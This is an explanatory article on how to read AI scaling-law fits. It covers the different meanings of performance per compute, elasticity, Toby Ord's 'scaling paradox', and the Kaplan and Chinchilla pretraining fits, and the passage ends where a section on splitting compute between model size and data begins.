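# Performance per unit of compute and performance at total compute: how to read scaling-law fits

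## What a scaling-law fit is, and four meanings of "per compute"

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI system's performance to the resources that went into it, usually model size, data and computation. Researchers find the formula by training models of different sizes, measuring how well each one performs and fitting a smooth curve to the results. Developers use the curve to plan a large training run before paying for it, and outside observers use it to argue about whether AI progress is slowing down.

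Those arguments often involve two trends that seem to conflict. Performance can keep rising with computation across a whole chart, while the performance gained per unit of computation, plotted from the same training runs, falls towards zero. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, calls scaling first "shockingly impressive" and then "shockingly unimpressive", partly based on the same charts. It concludes that AI progress over time has been impressive even if progress per unit of resource has not. Both descriptions can be accurate because "performance per compute" has several meanings, and the quantities they describe can move in opposite directions.

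### Compute, loss and scores

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a model that uses every parameter to process every token, the usual rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (Lu, 2026, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*). The 6 covers making each prediction, tracing its error back through the model and updating the parameters. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2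 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

Researchers measure the result in two main ways. One is loss, which measures prediction error, so lower is better. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-twenty chance has a loss of about 3.0, and a model that always gives it a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

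A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. Here, higher is better. In practice the scale may not start at zero, because guessing earns about 25 percent on a test with four options per question. It ends at 100 percent, so the score must eventually stop rising even if the model keeps improving. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the loss is still improving.

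### Fitting a curve and extending it

To fit a curve, a researcher picks a formula with a few unknown constants and uses a computer to find the values that bring the curve closest to the measured points, often by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between them. Extrapolation means reading the fitted curve at more compute than any run in the fit used. Most of the risk in using a fit comes from extrapolation, and so does its practical value.

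Zhao warns that the word "law" is too strong. A fit describes one controlled family of runs that share an architecture, a data mix, a training procedure and an evaluation, and changing any of these can change the curve. A curve may pass close to every measured point and still predict larger runs badly, so a sensible check is to fit the smaller runs and test the prediction on the largest. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that, even if the formula is right, uncertainty about the curve's steepness produces an error band that widens as the forecast moves away from the measured runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, found that studies differ in their equation, training set-up and fitting method, and that each of these can affect the conclusion.

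### Four curve shapes

Four formulas cover most of the fits in this literature. Below, L is loss, P is a score, C is compute, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What the curve does |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | L = K/C^g | Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−g). |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + K/C^g | Each tenfold increase multiplies only the part of the loss above the floor E by 10^(−g). |
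| Log-linear | P = a + b·log10(C) | Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, b. |
| Sigmoid | P = P0 + (A − P0)/(1 + (M/C)^s) | The score climbs from P0 towards a ceiling A and is halfway there at compute M. |

The constant g is the scaling exponent. When g is small, even a large multiple of compute reduces loss only slightly. The floor E, or irreducible loss, is the level that the fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the curve must eventually level off, which a plain power law cannot predict because it approaches zero.

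The version with a floor follows from a simple model of what limits training. Lu starts with one error term for model size and another for data, L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β. Because C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text. If the developer always picks the split with the lowest loss, the two error terms shrink at the same rate and combine into a single term, K/C^g, where g = αβ/(α + β). In Zhao's textbook example, α is 1/2 and β is 1/4, values chosen only for illustration, so g is 1/6. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. The derivation assumes a good split at every budget, so runs with poorly chosen model sizes would follow a different curve.

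*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success), treats the log-linear score formula as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid (S-shaped) one. The sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so runs that all fall in that range can look log-linear whether or not scores would level off with more compute. The log-linear formula cannot hold forever on a benchmark. A model that scores 50 percent and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would reach 100 percent after five such increases, and the formula would then predict scores above 100 percent.

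### What logarithmic axes do

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, rather than equal additions as on an ordinary axis. The values 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP are therefore evenly spaced, although the second interval covers ten times as much compute as the first.

A log-linear curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis and an ordinary score axis. On ordinary axes, the same data rise steeply at the left and then run almost flat. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that the straight version makes the scaling look better than it is, because each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. That is a fair warning about how much compute further gains take, but an ordinary compute axis squeezes all but the largest runs into a sliver at the left. When only the compute axis is logarithmic,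 a sigmoid shows its S shape, with a nearly straight middle, and a power law in loss falls steeply at first and then more gently.

A power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the loss has a floor E, the line bends and flattens as the loss nears E. Subtracting E first restores the straight line, because log(L − E) = log K − g·log C. But nobody observes E directly. The fit estimates it along with K and g, and Zhao cautions that an error in E can distort the estimate of the exponent g.

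Readers can learn very little from how steep any such line looks, because chart software stretches the axes until the data fill the frame. A very shallow power law and a steep one can both run from corner to corner. Forethought criticizes some of the best-known scaling charts for this problem, which readers can avoid by checking the numbers on the axes.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, use "linear-log" for the relationship that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* calls "log-linear".

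A calendar axis can hide the cost of progress, just as a logarithmic compute axis can. If developers multiply their compute by a constant factor every year, each year on the chart corresponds to a fixed step on a logarithmic compute axis. Steady yearly gains and a log-linear curve then describe the same relationship, and neither shows how fast spending on compute is growing.

### Four things people mean by performance per compute

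To illustrate the differences, suppose one training method produces four models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last and scoring 10 points higher.

| Compute (units) | Score | Average return | Marginal return since the previous run | Return per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 10 |

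Performance rises throughout the table. Average and marginal return both fall sharply, while the return per tenfold increase in compute stays constant. "Returns are falling fast" and "returns are holding steady" could therefore both be correct readings of the table, because they refer to different measures of return.

Average return is performance divided by total compute, P/C. It stays constant only if performance grows in proportion to compute, so that doubling the compute doubles the score. A true plateau above zero is therefore very good news, but it can't last long if the score has an upper bound. An apparent plateau on a chart of average return is often a decline hidden by the scale of the axis, because next to a starting value of 20, both 0.4 and 0.05 look like zero. Average return also depends on which score counts as zero. Counting only the points above random guessing would change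 every entry in the average-return column but not the next two columns. Loss needs some conversion before the ratio means anything, because lower loss is better.

Marginal return is the extra performance from one more unit of compute, dP/dC, which is the slope of the curve on ordinary axes. If it levelled off above zero, the curve would become a straight line on those axes, and if it levelled off at zero, performance would have stopped improving. For a power law, Zhao and Ren give the marginal reduction in loss as gK/C^(g+1), which shrinks from the first run onwards. Falling marginal returns are therefore part of the formula and don't indicate that the law has broken down. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point when it distinguishes power-law improvement from constant marginal benefit.

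Return per tenfold is the extra performance from multiplying compute by ten. It is the slope on a logarithmic compute axis, and at any point it equals the marginal return times about 2.3 times C. If it levels off above zero, the curve is log-linear and the marginal return falls in proportion to 1/C. Under a power law with a floor, each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before. Under a sigmoid, return per tenfold grows until the midpoint and then falls toward zero at the ceiling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses "marginal accuracy gain" for the gain per tenfold increase in compute. By that definition, the "marginal" returns in the first three rows of a table like the one above would be constant, while returns per unit of compute would fall tenfold.

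Compute efficiency is a different kind of quantity because it compares two training methods, either by their performance at the same budget or by the compute they need to reach the same performance. Suppose a new method reaches a score of 40 with 50 units of compute, where the old one took 100. The new method is twice as efficient at that score, and 100 units spent on it count as 200 units of effective compute, measured in terms of the old method. If the two methods' curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, the new one will score about 43 at a budget of 100. A plateau in compute efficiency means that new methods have stopped beating old ones at equal budgets, but performance can still rise if budgets keep growing.

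Forethought distinguishes a scaling curve that shifts left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, from one that becomes steeper or levels off at a higher score. It considers the latter two changes more substantial progress. Only the leftward shift can be summarized by a single efficiency factor. With a steeper curve or a higher ceiling, the factor depends on the compute budget or score at which one compares the methods, and a new method can be worse at small budgets but better at large ones.

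Lu uses "efficiency" differently, to mean the amount of model computation that hardware and software deliver per unit of energy. A better chip raises this efficiency but doesn't change the curve of loss against FLOP.

### What "total compute" includes

Each of these measures also depends on what C includes. In most scaling-law fits, C is the training compute of a single run, which 6ND approximates.

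A second definition adds inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. Zhao writes this total as the sum of training and inference compute and stresses that the two behave differently. Training is one large computation that improves every later answer, whereas extra inference improves only the answer at hand. Which of the two uses more compute depends on how much the model is used. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so the one-billion-parameter model from earlier uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its inference compute would match its training compute after about 60 million such answers. A model that generates long chains of reasoning, or tries each problem many times, would reach that point after far fewer questions.

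The line between training and inference is not always clear. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that a laboratory uses inside a more complex training programme. Analyses could differ on whether to count the second kind as inference or training.

The widest definition counts all the compute a developer uses for research, including pilot runs, failed runs, experiments on new methods and the small runs used to fit the scaling law. The choice of definition affects compute efficiency most. A developer that uses a lot of compute on small experiments may find a method that makes its final run look very efficient, even though the developer used more compute overall than a rival that simply trained a bigger model.

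## When returns per unit of compute can fall while performance rises

Average return, P/C, falls whenever compute C grows by a larger factor than performance P does, even if performance keeps rising. If a 1 percent increase in compute raises performance by about e percent, economists call e the elasticity of performance with respect to compute. Performance rises while average return falls when e is between 0 and 1.

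### The elasticity identity

In symbols, e = d ln P / d ln C, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of P/C is ln P − ln C, so average return changes with compute at the rate

d ln(P/C) / d ln C = e − 1.

Performance rises with compute when the elasticity e is above zero, and average return falls when e is below one, so both happen when e is between zero and one. At e = 1, average return stays constant and performance grows in proportion to compute. At e = 0, performance is flat and average return falls as 1/C. On any chart of average return, if compute rose tenfold and average return fell by less than a factor of ten, performance went up.

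The four models that score 20, 30, 40 and 50 in the earlier example follow P = 20 + 10·log10(C/C0), where C0 is the compute of the smallest model. Their average return falls by factors of 6.7, 7.5 and 8 from one model to the next. Each factor is below ten because compute rises tenfold at each step while the score also rises. The factors get closer to ten because the elasticity, e = 4.34/P, falls from 0.22 for the smallest model to 0.087 for the largest.

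The marginal return equals the elasticity, e, times the average return, so it is below the average whenever e is less than one. At 1,000 C0, one more unit of compute adds about 0.0043 points, while the average return is 0.05 points per unit.

Elasticity, like average return, depends on which score counts as zero. If random guessing earns 15 of the smallest model's 20 points, the model's elasticity on the remaining 5 points is 0.87, even though the model hasn't changed.

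### Returns on the four curve shapes

The table below applies these definitions to the four standard curves, using the same constants as before. For the two loss curves, "return" means a reduction in loss. For the sigmoid, q is the fraction of the rise from P0 to the ceiling A that has occurred so far, so q is 0.5 at the midpoint. The factor 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten.

| Curve | Marginal return | Return per tenfold | Improvement still available |
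|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in loss | gK/C^(g+1) | 2.3·gK/C^g | At most the current loss, L |
| Power law with a floor | gK/C^(g+1) | 2.3·gK/C^g | At most L − E |
| Log-linear | 0.43·b/C | b | No limit in the formula |
| Sigmoid | s(A − P0)·q(1 − q)/C | 2.3·s(A − P0)·q(1 − q) | At most A − P |

On the sigmoid, the return per tenfold increase in compute depends on compute only through q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half, so the return peaks at the midpoint. Suppose a score rises from 20 towards a ceiling of 80 with s = 1 and reaches its midpoint at compute M. At M/100, M/10, M, 10M and 100M, the scores are 20.6, 25.5, 50, 74.5 and 79.4. Successive tenfold increases therefore add about 5, 25, 25 and 5 points.

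Marginal return on the same curve falls from the start, because the C in the denominator grows faster than q(1 − q). A researcher who had only the first three runs would see accelerating progress on a logarithmic compute axis and diminishing returns on a linear one. With a steeper sigmoid (s = 2), marginal return rises at first but peaks when the score has made only a quarter of its total gain.

Writers use "diminishing returns" for several of these patterns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the phrase for curves that are nearly flat at the right-hand edge of a logarithmic compute axis. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a one-sentence note on Gwern Branwen's website, uses it only for results worse than the known power law predicts. By that definition, a training run that lands exactly on its forecast power law does not show diminishing returns, even though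 its marginal returns are falling.

### When a shrinking slope implies a ceiling

Let r be the return per tenfold and let x = log10 C. The total gain between two compute budgets is the area under r when plotted against x:

P(x2) − P(x1) = ∫ r(x) dx, taken from x1 to x2.

A rising curve has a ceiling only if the area under r to the right of the current budget is finite. If r settles at any level above zero, that area is infinite and there is no ceiling. If r shrinks towards zero, whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast it shrinks.

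Two curves can both gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute at x = 1 but differ in whether their total gain has a limit. On the first, r falls in proportion to 1/x, or 1/log C, so the total gain from x = 1 is 10·ln x, which has no limit. On the second, r falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), losing about a fifth of its value with each tenfold increase, so the total gain never exceeds about 43 points.

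Over the next nine tenfold increases, though, the curve with a ceiling gains 38 points and the one without gains 23. The curve without a ceiling overtakes the other only after about 76 tenfold increases, far beyond any conceivable budget. Whether the formula has a ceiling can therefore matter much less than how much the curve rises over the range of compute that developers can afford.

The same test can be applied to published fits. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* analyses accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and finds that the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls in proportion to C^(−0.554), so each tenfold increase reduces the slope to 28 percent of its previous value. The remaining area, which is the total gain still to come, is about 0.8 times the current slope. Almost all of the gain has therefore already been made, and the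 paper's curve approaches an asymptote near 95 percent.

The paper also gives the gain as roughly one to two points per tenfold increase in compute, which can hold over only a short stretch of such a curve. With that exponent, if one tenfold increase adds 2 points, the next adds about 0.6. The ceiling is partly an assumption, because the paper builds its accuracy curve from a loss formula that already contains a floor.

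A power law in loss with g = 0.05 passes the same test for a ceiling because loss cannot fall below zero, but its remaining area is nearly nine times its current slope. Both curves have limits and shrinking slopes, yet they imply very different amounts of further progress.

### Which plateaus leave room for gains

The table sets out what each kind of plateau implies about performance while it lasts.

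| What levels off | Can performance still rise? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, as compute grows | No | Elasticity is zero and average return falls as 1/C |
| Average return, above zero | Yes | Performance grows in proportion to compute |
| Average return, apparently near zero | Possibly | Performance rises if average return falls more slowly than 1/C |
| Marginal return, above zero | Yes | Every extra unit of compute adds the same amount |
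| Return per tenfold, above zero | Yes | Every tenfold increase adds the same amount |
| Return per tenfold, shrinking towards zero | Yes | The area under the slope determines how much |
| Compute efficiency | Yes, if compute grows | Developers can still move along the existing curve |
| Compute budget | Yes, if efficiency improves | Better methods get more from the same budget |
| Compute budget and compute efficiency together | No | Effective compute has stopped growing |

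The last three rows assume that performance depends only on effective compute. If F is the gain in efficiency since some reference date, a log-linear trend becomes

P = a + b·log10(C·F) = a + b·log10 C + b·log10 F.

Growth in training compute and better algorithms both increase effective compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimates that training compute grows 4-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

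If efficiency stopped improving while compute kept growing, the score would rise at about 56 percent of its previous rate (log 4 / log 12 = 0.60/1.08). A score that had been gaining 10.8 points a year would gain 6. If compute stopped growing while efficiency kept improving, the score would rise at about 44 percent of its previous rate. On a chart of score against date, either stall would appear as a bend to a less steep straight line, not a plateau.

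*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue against the idea that AI progress is about to stall. It accepts that returns to compute are logarithmic, but argues that even if investment in AI stabilised as a share of the economy, algorithms would still improve about 3-fold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Effective compute would then grow tenfold every 1.6 years. On the figures above, that is 58 percent of the earlier pace, so progress would slow markedly but be far from stagnating.

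The outcome is worse if the annual supply of power and hardware stays fixed and nothing makes it more efficient. Lu models this case by adding up compute over time and inserting the total into a power law with a floor. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the share of the original excess loss that remains after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2))^(−g).

Efficiency here means computation per unit of energy. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, ten years without efficiency gains would leave 86 percent of the excess loss. Doubling efficiency every two years would leave 75 percent, and doubling it every 16 months would leave 69 percent. Without efficiency gains, total compute grows linearly, so each year adds a smaller percentage than the last and progress keeps slowing.

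*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) gives a starker example, with an exponent of 0.048 and no floor on loss. Cutting loss to 68 percent of its starting value takes about 3,000 times the compute. Supplying that much would take millennia on fixed hardware, but about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years. These figures are all optimistic because, without a floor, the modeled loss can approach zero.

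### How the performance scale changes the answer

All of these curves depend on how performance is measured. If another measure V rises with P, its elasticity with respect to compute is e multiplied by the elasticity of V with respect to P. V's elasticity with respect to compute can therefore be large even when e is small, if V responds strongly enough to P.

In this example, a model's accuracy on a single step follows a sigmoid from 0 to 100 percent, with s = 1 and a midpoint at one unit of compute. The table shows the same four results in three ways. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column gives the number of consecutive steps the model can complete with a 50 percent chance of making no mistake.

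| Compute (units) | Accuracy | Odds of success | Steps at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 |

Accuracy has almost stopped improving by the last row. Odds have no ceiling, and they have grown exactly in proportion to compute, so their average return is constant. The number of steps has grown nearly as fast as compute.

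The formula behind the last column comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Setting that equal to a target success rate s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). At a 50 percent target, tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps require step accuracies of 50, 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent. Each doubling of task length therefore requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

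The derivation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

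Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each model family.

In the same experiments, a model also became less accurate once its own earlier mistakes appeared in its context, and making the model larger did not fix this. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did not have the problem. The formula still shows that accuracy can understate progress, but these results make it a poor way to forecast task length from a short test.

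*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares leading models with models whose developers increase compute more slowly. It plots the gap between them in the length of task they can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR, and in their chance of success on tasks of fixed length. The two measures can give different results for the same models. A lagging model can catch up on a fixed task because the leader's success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but task length has no such limit.

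Loss is a logarithm, so halving it can reflect a large change in the model's predictions. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25 percent for the correct next token, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 5 percent. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore makes the correct token 20 times as likely in the model's predictions, though neither the halving nor the 20-fold increase measures how much more useful the model has become.

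Some comparisons do not depend on the scale used to measure performance. If performance rises on one measure, it rises on every other measure that increases with that one. The extra compute needed to move from one given level of performance to another is also the same on all these measures, because changing the measure only relabels the two levels.

### Is the scaling paradox right?

That last point supports the core of Ord's argument in the Forethought essay. He uses a 2020 OpenAI chart in which test loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Because the chart's exponent is about 0.05, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, and doubling accuracy takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. A reader can reject his definition of accuracy and still accept that reducing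 the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

Ord contrasts this with the impression that the models made on people. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was clearly better than the last. His explanation is that early supporters of scaling saw how much further spending could rise, since a large company could still pay for experiments that no university could afford. Because spending grew so quickly, progress over time could be fast even with an elasticity well below one.

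Ord's reading of a later study is less convincing. The 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, from the AI company DeepMind, plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes and gets a line that bends. Ord takes the bend to mean that loss scales even worse than a power law. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend, and the loss above the floor may still follow a power law. Ord is right that each further reduction in total loss takes more compute, but we can't infer much from the bend alone about how good the training method is.

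Ord also argues that better algorithms only shift the scaling curve to the left without changing its shape, as a faster version of a brute-force search would. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a possible theoretical reason for this. Its hypothesis, which still needs full verification, is that the exponents are set by a few broad features, including the softmax function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. Details of architecture and data would change only the coefficients.

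Ord's description seems to fit some refinements to training and architecture better than it fits the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one loss threshold and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. The gain from replacing SGD with Adam, another common training algorithm, looked constant across scales, as did the gain from the changes between early and modern transformers.

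*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some architectures change the exponent itself. The largest effect came from enlarging the model during training. One such 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on benchmark tasks with about one-twentieth of the compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so part of that gap may come from other improvements since then. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), which reviews evidence on what alters these curves, cites a similar result from physics, where networks with the right symmetries built in had different exponents when predicting forces between atoms.

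A change in exponent can matter a great deal without ending diminishing returns. Suppose a new method raises g from 0.05 to 0.06. Its efficiency advantage over the old method grows in proportion to C^0.2, or by a factor of four for every thousandfold increase in compute. Halving the loss still takes about 100,000 times the compute, a tenth of the millionfold increase the old method needs.

The stall calculation, which treated compute and efficiency as independent, may understate the slowdown. If some new methods show their full benefit only in large runs, a halt in compute growth would also reduce measured efficiency gains, and the trend would keep less than 44 percent of its pace.

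Even where Ord is right about the shape of the curve, constant-factor efficiency improvements compound if they recur every year. Five annual threefold improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 243. On a log-linear curve, performance at a fixed amount of compute then rises steadily for as long as the improvements continue.

### Whether value can grow faster than quality

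In the Forethought essay, Ord raises the most important objection to his own argument. Financial returns might rise very quickly with technical quality, in which case revenue could scale well with compute even though quality scales badly. If revenue grew faster than compute, each extra unit of compute would earn more than the one before. That would help explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

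In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He claims that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Suppose intelligence rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute. If each unit multiplies value by ten, value grows in proportion to compute and the average return is constant. Returns fall if the multiple is smaller than ten and rise if it is larger. If value grew super-exponentially with intelligence, the multiple would eventually exceed any fixed number, but Altman offers no measurement to show that value grows this way.

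Rob Wiblin, interviewing Ord for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, suggested that loss might be a distraction and that revenue could be a better measure. Ord agreed that it might be, but warned that the economic drive behind scaling could weaken if ten times the training compute brought in only five times the revenue.

That case has an elasticity of about 0.7. For example, a company might start by earning $10 for every dollar it spends on compute. After one tenfold increase in spending, it would earn $5 per dollar, after two, $2.50, and after three, $1.25. Its revenue would then be 125 times what it was at the start and would still exceed its compute bill. But it would have earned only about 87 cents from the last dollar it spent on compute, so it would have made more profit by stopping earlier.

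The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this could limit capabilities. It estimates that the compute for current leading training runs costs about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If those investments failed to generate revenue, companies might cut back sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

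OpenAI's published figures look like an elasticity of one. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Revenue per gigawatt stayed close to $10 billion while total revenue grew tenfold. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, believes that more compute would have brought even faster growth.

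Those figures prompted an exchange in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), which invited responses to Ord's essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ben West, a commenter, took OpenAI to be arguing that value grows exponentially along with costs. He noted that a simple wage calculation would not support this. If a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, doubling the task length cannot justify more than doubling the compute cost. But he found that calculation implausibly simple and asked for evidence on how value changes with capability.

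Ord accepted the figures but rejected the causal interpretation. Revenue depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers, as well as on how compute affects intelligence. He thought it would be a fluke for these factors to combine into an exponent of almost exactly one. Ord considered it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have produced ten times the revenue.

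His scepticism seems justified. By Friar's own account, revenue pays for the next round of compute, so compute and revenue affect each other, and three annual totals cannot separate the two effects. Also, the capacity figures measure electrical power and don't distinguish compute used to train better models from compute used to serve more customers. OpenAI's average return on capacity was flat, but that doesn't show what a larger training run would have earned.

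In the same thread, Tremlett and Ord describe a more limited forecast than the essay's title might suggest. Ord is neutral on whether the pretraining scaling laws will continue to hold. He expects adding more chips to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, though he allows that new forms of scaling could take over from the old ones. If compute's contribution halved and efficiency kept improving 3-fold a year, the log-linear trend in the earlier example would continue at about 72 percent of its pace. Ord expected only slight slowing in 2026 and more noticeable slowing from 2027, so rising scores in 2026 are compatible with his forecast.

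## Pretraining experiments: how loss falls as compute grows

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The best evidence about its returns to compute comes from controlled sweeps, in which one team trains many models with the same recipe but varies model size and the amount of training text. Many of the formulas that people still argue about come from two older sweeps, published in 2020 and 2022. Both found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but only the later formula includes a minimum loss that more compute cannot reduce. The two teams also gave developers conflicting advice about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text.

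### A power law without a floor

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied model size, the amount of text (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens), the shape of the network and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Shape had little effect on the loss, which moved by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

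Scale mattered much more, with loss following a power law in model size, data and compute as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent. Ord's figure of a millionfold increase in compute to halve the loss is based on this compute exponent. Before Kaplan and colleagues corrected for inefficient batch sizes, their compute exponent was 0.057, at which halving the loss would take only about 190,000 times the compute.

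The formula has no floor, although the researchers knew that the trend had to level off because text is not fully predictable. They also found a contradiction in their own results. They advised spending most of a growing budget on bigger models and increasing data slowly, but far enough along the curve, the predicted loss would be lower than so little data could support. The two trends crossed at around 10^24 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, so at least one of them had to fail by then, though the researchers thought the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

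### A power law with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a separate error term for model size and for data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

The paper rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the extra digits. When every compute budget is split optimally between N and D, the scaling exponent g is 0.155. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 30 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about 90 times the compute. A total loss below about 3.4 cannot be halved, because the result would be below the floor.

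*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a short forum post, rearranged the two formulas so that both give loss as a function of compute alone. The table shows the loss from each formula at four compute budgets. The two teams used different text and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so the shapes of the curves are more informative than the exact gaps between them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Kaplan curve | Loss, Hoffmann curve |
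|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

The curves differ by about 2 percent or less between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, so measurements in that range would barely distinguish a curve with a floor from one without. At 10^26 FLOP, they differ by almost half a point of loss.

The exponents, 0.050 and 0.155, are closer than they look because the first applies to the whole loss and the second only to the part above the floor. For a curve with loss L, floor E and exponent g, a 1 percent increase in compute reduces the total loss by about g(L − E)/L percent. At 10^20 FLOP, 35 percent of the loss on the Hoffmann curve lies above the floor, so the reduction is about 0.055 percent, close to the 0.050 percent that Kaplan's exponent gives. At 10^24 FLOP, 12 percent lies above the floor, and the reduction is about 0.018 percent. A tenfold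 increase in compute then reduces the total loss by only 3.5 percent, though it still removes 30 percent of the part above the floor.

### Splitting a budget between model and data

Compute-optimal training means choosing, for each budget, the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss.

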